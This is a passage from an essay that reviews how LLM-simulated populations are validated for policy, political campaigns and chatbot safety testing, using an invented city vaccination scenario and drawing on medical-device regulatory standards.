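The second case was a game in which players contribute to a shared fund. The agents from the first game reproduced only three of six known effects of gossip and exclusion, so Cross and colleagues added a component that prompted agents to consider their long-term earnings. The researchers then predicted that letting groups talk before each round would raise contributions further. This result also comes only from the simulation.

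The order of work is sensible, and stopping at the simplest agent that fits limits the number of tunable choices. But the first stage is calibration, and none of the results matched in the punishment game involved secrecy, so the match gives little reason to trust the predicted 16 points. Relying on it would be the kind of substitution that Hullman and colleagues contrast with statistical correction. Both new predictions are also familiar ideas, that people behave better when watched and that talking helps groups cooperate, so a language model might have produced them from its training data. A human experiment would therefore mainly test the size of the predicted effects.

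Manning and Horton checked their frozen agents' predictions on people, but those agents made choices in short games and did not form a society that changes over time.

*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compares simulated and human treatment effects for both individuals and groups. For individuals, the median error averaged 0.224 across three tasks with the language model alone and 0.112 after correction with a quarter of the human answers. Group effects followed the same pattern, with more uncertainty in settings where participants gave advice. Not all of the improvement can be credited to combining the two sources, because the human answers alone also give an estimate of the effect.

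### Plausible agents and "what if" questions

Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the usual way of building LLM agents does not support claims about a policy's effects. Researchers mostly optimise and check agents for staying in character and talking plausibly, but predicting that one policy would work better than another requires agents whose decisions change for the right reasons when incentives or information change. An agent can sound like a hesitant resident and still react wrongly to a cash payment. Li and Tao expect fine-tuning to help only partly, because an agent that imitates people more closely may still not respond to new incentives as they would.

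They are right that plausible conversation is no evidence for such claims, and the Swedish and Ghanaian trials support their doubts about imitation. But the claims could still be true. Nobody trained GPT-4 to predict experiments, yet its predictions matched those of human forecasters on results it could not have seen. A model's training objective is a reason to test its predictions about interventions, and the test results should determine how much we trust them. So far, the results support some trust in predictions about how people respond individually to a text, and very little in predictions about how a policy spreads through a simulated society.

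Li and Tao's other objection is more practical. Many policies work by changing what people see, what they can do or what it costs them, and a simulation made mostly of conversation may have no way to represent such a change. The modeller then describes the policy in an extra sentence in the prompt, which can create an effect that would not occur in reality or hide one that would.

Adding the neighbourhood's uptake to every agent's prompt would overstate the figure's direct effect if only some residents read it. Suppose that reading the figure makes a resident 10 percentage points more likely to get vaccinated, but only one resident in five reads it. The direct effect on the city is 2 points, but the simulation would predict 10, even if every agent reacted exactly as a real reader would. Conversation might spread the news further, but estimating by how much requires a simulation that specifies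 who reads the figures and whom they tell. In a trial with ten neighbourhoods, the city could ask residents whether they had seen the figures. Their answers would show whether the simulation failed because too few people read the figures or because readers reacted differently from the agents.

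## Evidence to require before use in policy or safety evaluation

How much evidence to require from a simulated population depends on how its results will be used. If the invented city's team uses its simulation to think of questions for a residents' survey, a mistake wastes one line of the questionnaire. But if officials rely on it to publish uptake figures for all 20 neighbourhoods, a mistake could lower uptake across the city, and they might not notice for months.

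### Where people already use simulated populations

Most published examples from government and public health are still research. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating large populations over time, compares its results with records including census trends and past procurement outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *Simulating Politics* project is exploring how LLM agents might simulate policy-making and international negotiations. Ye and colleagues list studies that test public-health measures and epidemic responses on simulated people. Errors in public-health decisions, such as when to close schools, can lead to deaths or needlessly disrupt children's education. *SocioVerse2* acknowledges that language models may under-represent populations missing from their training text, so the errors could be largest for people whom officials already know little about. It also states that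 claims about real causal effects need external validation.

Political campaigns want to know which message to use and whom to send it to. During a UK general election, the polling company Ipsos showed AI personas of voters statements from local candidates and news summaries of the debates. Ipsos' *Marginal Moments* reports that four in five personas then preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously preferred, and that the candidates' statements influenced them much more than the debates did. A campaign that believed this might move its budget from television to leaflets, and it would learn of a mistake only on election night, if at all. Ipsos recommends the personas mainly for early creative work and for making descriptions of voter groups more vivid. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), the Yale researcher Claudio Novelli says that some decisions, such as whether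 a party should enter an alliance, are too risky to base on simulated voters.

Developers can also test AI products on simulated users. MatrAIx's *Simulating the World with 8.3 Billion Persona Agents* advertises open-source software for this and offers to evaluate chatbots on safety, helpfulness and customer satisfaction. Developers would use the results to decide whether to release a chatbot, so a dangerous fault that the simulated users miss could reach real users.

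In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate six AI developers, a regulator and several kinds of funder, while 51 groups of consumers followed hand-written rules. They used the simulation to study whether benchmark organisers should keep their questions and weighting private. Privacy narrowed the gap between benchmark scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. An organiser who trusted a wrong result could steer buyers towards the wrong models, so Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses for others to test.

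Researchers also test moderation rules and feed designs on simulated social networks. A platform that adopted the wrong rule could silence legitimate users or help abuse spread. Li and Tao warn that weak validation can lead to brittle or biased recommendations in such cases, especially once conditions change.

### Standards proposed for LLM simulations

Many published simulations would fail a demanding standard. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* reviewed 21 studies and found that seven made no comparison with human behaviour. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) identified six recurring methodological pitfalls in a review of more than 40 papers.

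The most detailed proposal is TRAILS, the audit scheme from Ye and colleagues. It tests whether a conclusion holds under reasonable changes to the simulation, and it requires more evidence for stronger claims. Someone who only wants a hypothesis should show that the pattern doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or language model. Someone who claims to know why a pattern arises must also vary the agents' descriptions and memory, the interaction rules, the environment and how the outcome is measured. Claims about policies face the highest standard, because readers may take a simulated effect for a reliable prediction. The requirements are also stricter when the stakes are higher or the agents can act more freely.

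The scheme covers changes to the agents, their interactions and the whole system. Before seeing any results, the team writes down its claim, the alternatives it will try and how much the results could change and still be consistent with the claim. It also states which alternatives represent real differences between societies. The audit ends in one of four verdicts: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

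Ye and colleagues' own simulations illustrate two of these verdicts. When like-minded agents were more often connected in their social network, 54% of interactions were between agents with the same view, compared with 46% when like-minded agents were less often connected. The claim that agents mostly interact with their own side is therefore scope-limited, since it holds only in some kinds of network. Their claim of stable cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is implementation-sensitive, because changing the persona's format shifted cooperation by 76 points.

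This kind of audit can't show that a conclusion is true of people. If every language model makes agents too agreeable, a result may be the same in every version and still be wrong. Ye and colleagues accept that conclusions about human behaviour also need external validation.

*LLM Social-Simulation Agents in the Wild Cannot Serve as Social Scientific Evidence* addresses simulated results that pass for human evidence and then influence policy. A companion version proposes a six-item disclosure checklist meant to expose this problem in the step-by-step record of what agents did, because the final score can't reveal it. For the city, the useful record would show whether agents had seen their neighbours' decisions before getting vaccinated. Disclosure helps outsiders find faults but doesn't set a minimum accuracy, so a team can disclose everything and still have a poor simulation.

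*Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a 2026 position paper, warns that people may deploy simulators in high-stakes areas before validating them. It calls for shared benchmarks, open data and reproducible protocols. Shared benchmarks would let an official compare two suppliers on the same test, which is impossible while each supplier chooses its own. But once the human answers are public, developers may train the next language models on them, so the benchmark's organisers would have to keep some of the data private and replace it regularly.

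*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a matrix of permitted uses for political parties. Under this proposal, a party that wants to observe how voters form opinions together must always use a human focus group. A party that only wants to compare messages can use simple personas for internal brainstorming, but it needs a simulation that draws on data about real voters for operational decisions. Before paying for advertisements or targeting voters, it must also test the message on people. In the paper's hypothetical campaign, simulated swing voters respond best to message A, but real ones respond most strongly to message B, and the party chooses B.

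It makes sense to set stricter requirements when the stakes are higher. But the matrix grades simulations mainly by the data and human input that go into them, which is a poor guide to accuracy. The digital twins described earlier used far more personal data than agents with a short demographic persona, yet performed hardly any better.

### How medical regulators judge simulations

Engineers who simulate medical devices have had a graded standard since 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (ASME V&V 40). Its main rule is that a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse the consequences of a wrong decision. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built on this standard in its guidance for device manufacturers, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling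 and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023).

Pras Pathmanathan, an FDA scientist, explained the procedure in an FDA webinar on the guidance (2024). The manufacturer starts with a precise question. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, while "Will it resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is about right. The manufacturer then describes the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. The next step is to assess the model risk, which combines two things:

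- **Model influence** is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, such as laboratory or clinical tests.
- **Decision consequence** is how much harm a wrong decision could do, taking account of both its severity and its probability.

The risk determines how rigorous the tests should be. When engineers compare a model with a laboratory experiment, for example, they might use one physical sample, several, or enough for a statistical analysis. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain why the planned evidence would be enough, and show the agency the plan, before carrying it out. It accepts a good calibration result as supporting evidence, but often only alongside validation on independent data.

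Engineers must also consider whether their tests resemble the intended use. *In silico trials* (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021) calls this applicability and gives the example of a model of how bone changes around a hip implant. Engineers may test the model on artificial bone in a laboratory, but doctors need to know what will happen in patients with different bones and movements. The city's test has a similar gap, because it covers twelve months without published figures and the simulation is meant for a future with them.

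All this takes a lot of work even for a narrow question. An ASME (2026) technical report applies the standard to a single example, finding the worst-case size of one knee-implant component to use in a fatigue test.

The 2023 guidance covers models built on physical or mechanistic principles and excludes machine learning, so a team can't cite it as approval for LLM agents. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (FDA, 2025) proposes extending the same reasoning to AI in drug development. It was still a draft in October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Draft Guidance on AI in Drug Development Explained* (2026).

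In the draft's first hypothetical example, an AI model alone decides which trial participants can go home after taking a drug that may cause a life-threatening reaction. The model's influence and the possible harm are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, an AI system checks from images whether vials contain the right amount of a drug, but staff also measure a sample from every batch. The possible harm is still high, but the extra measurements reduce the system's influence, so the model risk is medium. The city could reduce its model risk in the same way, by basing its decision mainly on a trial in a few neighbourhoods.

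### A graded standard for simulated populations

The table below is a synthesis of these proposals and the tests described in earlier sections. No regulator has adopted it.

| Use | Minimum tests | Pass criterion, fixed beforehand | What to disclose | When to test again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring ideas | Several wordings, repeated runs and at least two language models | The pattern appears in most runs of each model | That no people took part; the runs without the pattern | Someone wants to act on the result |
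| Describing a population | A random human sample that answers the same questions; checks of spread, subgroups and correlations where the claim uses them | Errors within tolerance for every reported group; a more precise estimate than the human sample alone gives | Sample size and response rate; results before and after correction | The language model, question or population changes, or events may have changed opinion |
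| Forecasting | Frozen settings, outcomes from after the training cutoff, and simple baselines | A smaller error than the best baseline; about 95% of outcomes within the 95% ranges | The freeze date, every setting tried and every forecast made | The language model or prompt changes, outcomes fall outside the ranges, or a new policy begins |
| Choosing between interventions | Measured effects of similar interventions, rival mechanisms and a full robustness audit | Smaller errors than a no-effect forecast; the whole range of likely effects lies on one side of the decision threshold | The effects predicted by every surviving setting and mechanism; why the test interventions resemble the new one | The language model or type of intervention changes, or the first real results arrive |
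| Clearing a system as safe | Known and deliberately planted faults, tests with experts and real users, and a gradual release | Evidence from real use puts the rate of harm below a set limit; the simulation finds an agreed share of the planted faults | Missed faults, harms left out of the simulation, and who ran the tests | The system, its safeguards, its users or the language model playing them changes, or a serious incident occurs |

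Teams should also run any tests from earlier rows that affect the claim. A forecast of the city's total doesn't need accurate subgroups, but deciding which neighbourhoods get a clinic does. Within each row, teams should require more evidence the more the decision relies on the model and the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision, as in V&V 40. A department ordering doses can accept fewer test outcomes than one deciding whether to close a clinic.

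Description and forecasting have their own rows because a simulation can do either well without reproducing the right mechanism, so a full audit of mechanisms is often unnecessary for these uses.

If a simulation misses its criterion, the team should limit how the simulation is used rather than change the criterion. The FDA sometimes lets a manufacturer that has missed some of its goals argue that its evidence is still sufficient. This can work when a regulator judges the argument, but a city that assesses its own simulation has no regulator to judge it.

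A new language model should always trigger retesting. The FDA draft warns that an AI model's performance can also change when its inputs start to differ from its training data. Rerunning a simulation is fairly cheap. One run of *SocioVerse2*, with 19,235 agents and 15 steps, took about 275,000 calls to a language model. At the June 2025 prices given earlier for a modest simulation, those calls would cost about $14 with the cheaper model and $275 with the stronger one.

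Suitable test data is harder to find because the new model's training data may contain the outcomes the team used to test the old model.

### What the city could use its simulation for

Applied to the invented city, the standard would give these results (all figures are invented):

| Proposed use | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the possibility that published figures make residents of high-uptake neighbourhoods relax | Pass | The pattern appears with three wordings and two language models |
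| Estimating how many adults citywide would accept a booster | Pass, with little benefit | Correction with 400 people gives a valid estimate, but the simulation probably adds the equivalent of only 16 to 38 more |
| Estimating the same figure for each neighbourhood | Fail | With 20 respondents in each, the margin of error is about 20 points |
| Ordering doses for months 16 to 18 | Provisional pass | The frozen simulation beat a simple trend line in months 13 to 15, and spare doses cost little |
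| Deciding to publish figures for every neighbourhood | Fail | Predicted effects range from a one-point drop to an eight-point gain, and the threshold is three points |
| Clearing a vaccination chatbot for release | Fail | Simulated residents can't establish how often real residents would get dangerous advice |

The dose forecast passes only provisionally because three months are too few to check whether the stated ranges are right.

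The officials can still use the simulation to plan a trial of publication. For example, its results might lead them to include neighbourhoods with both high and low uptake. If the simulation is wrong, the trial will be less efficient, but they will still base the decision to publish on what residents did.

### Objections to a strict standard

Strict requirements could block useful work where human data are scarce or impossible to collect, especially simulations of social networks and culture, which often have no direct human baseline. The first row of the table has light requirements, so it still allows the pilot and exploratory studies that Anthis and colleagues recommend.

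Indirect tests can sometimes support more ambitious uses. Engineers use a laboratory model to measure how much an implant heats up in an MRI scanner, because testing it on patients could burn them. Similarly, nobody can start a pandemic to test a simulation, but a team can check whether its agents react realistically to longer journeys, cash payments or frightening news. The team would then have to argue that these reactions would be similar in a pandemic.

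In an emergency such as an epidemic, waiting for such tests may do more harm than a poor forecast, so officials may reasonably consult a simulation that has passed none of them. They should then give its results no more weight than an untested opinion and prefer measures they can reverse.

Another objection is that experts' judgements are often untested too. In the *Nature* study, GPT-4 predicted the results of survey experiments about as well as pooled human forecasts did, so a rule that demands evidence only from simulations could lead to worse decisions. A fair rule would also require experts to record their predictions before a trial and would score them in the same way. Simulations are still at a disadvantage because thousands of agents that use the same language model share its errors, while the errors of several experts partly cancel if the experts think independently. Novelli and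 colleagues add that party strategists who rely on quick simulations may lose practice in interpreting real voters. Fewer people would then be able to notice that a simulation is wrong.

People can also game a checklist. A team could choose easy test cases, set a generous tolerance, or call a result exploratory and then let a minister quote it as evidence. Novelli and colleagues warn of "results shopping", in which a party faction commissions simulations until one supports its position. They recommend that one team commission a simulation and another interpret it, that an internal critic have the power to request alternatives, and that outsiders audit high-stakes uses. It would also help to base the requirements on how people use a result, whatever its label, and to have the auditor choose the test cases and keep the data. Determined teams could still get around these rules, but it would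 take more effort.

A simulation can pass validation honestly and still be unacceptable for some uses, because greater accuracy would make these uses more harmful. Novelli and colleagues, for example, would forbid political parties from using simulated voters to design attacks on another party, discourage people from voting or refine disinformation.

### Rare and unprecedented harms

The chatbot in the city's table shows why rare harms need separate treatment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in one conversation in 1,000, a resident has a dangerous allergy to a vaccine ingredient and doesn't mention it. In one in 100 of those conversations, the chatbot tells the resident to go ahead without asking about allergies. The rate of dangerous answers is one in 100,000 conversations, or about two a year if residents have 200,000 conversations a year.

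Even if the city's 10,000 agents behaved exactly like residents, one conversation with each would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the fault. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, or three in 10,000 here. At that rate, the chatbot could still give 60 dangerous answers a year.

Adding agents may not reveal problems that a smaller simulation missed. An agent whose prompt includes an allergy may mention it every time, while some real residents forget or don't think it matters. If no agent ever leaves it out, even 8.3 billion simulated conversations won't show what happens when a resident does.

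Creating the dangerous situation on purpose is much more efficient than waiting for it to arise in random conversations. If 300 test users hide an allergy and the chatbot never fails, the failure rate in that situation is probably below 1%. If records of real conversations show that the situation arises once in 1,000 conversations, this danger affects fewer than about one conversation in 100,000. Reaching the same limit with random conversations would take 300,000 of them. But the test covers only dangers somebody has thought of, and the test users must hide the allergy in the ways real residents do.

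When simulated users test a real chatbot, finding a fault is much stronger evidence than finding none. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the team has seen the real system fail and can repeat the conversation to check. A simulation alone can therefore justify delaying a release, but not going ahead with one. This doesn't apply when the harm is also simulated. If simulated residents riot after a city publishes its figures, the riot is only a hypothesis about what real residents might do.

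Some harms have no precedent to test against. Published figures might lead people to harass residents of low-uptake neighbourhoods, and if this has never happened anywhere, nobody can measure how well the simulation predicts it. The team can use the simulation to look for ways harassment might start, but it should not report a probability. The officials should not be reassured if no simulated resident harasses anyone, because developers train language models to be agreeable. The officials should first publish figures for only a few neighbourhoods, decide beforehand how many complaints would make them withdraw the figures, and ask someone outside the team to count the complaints.
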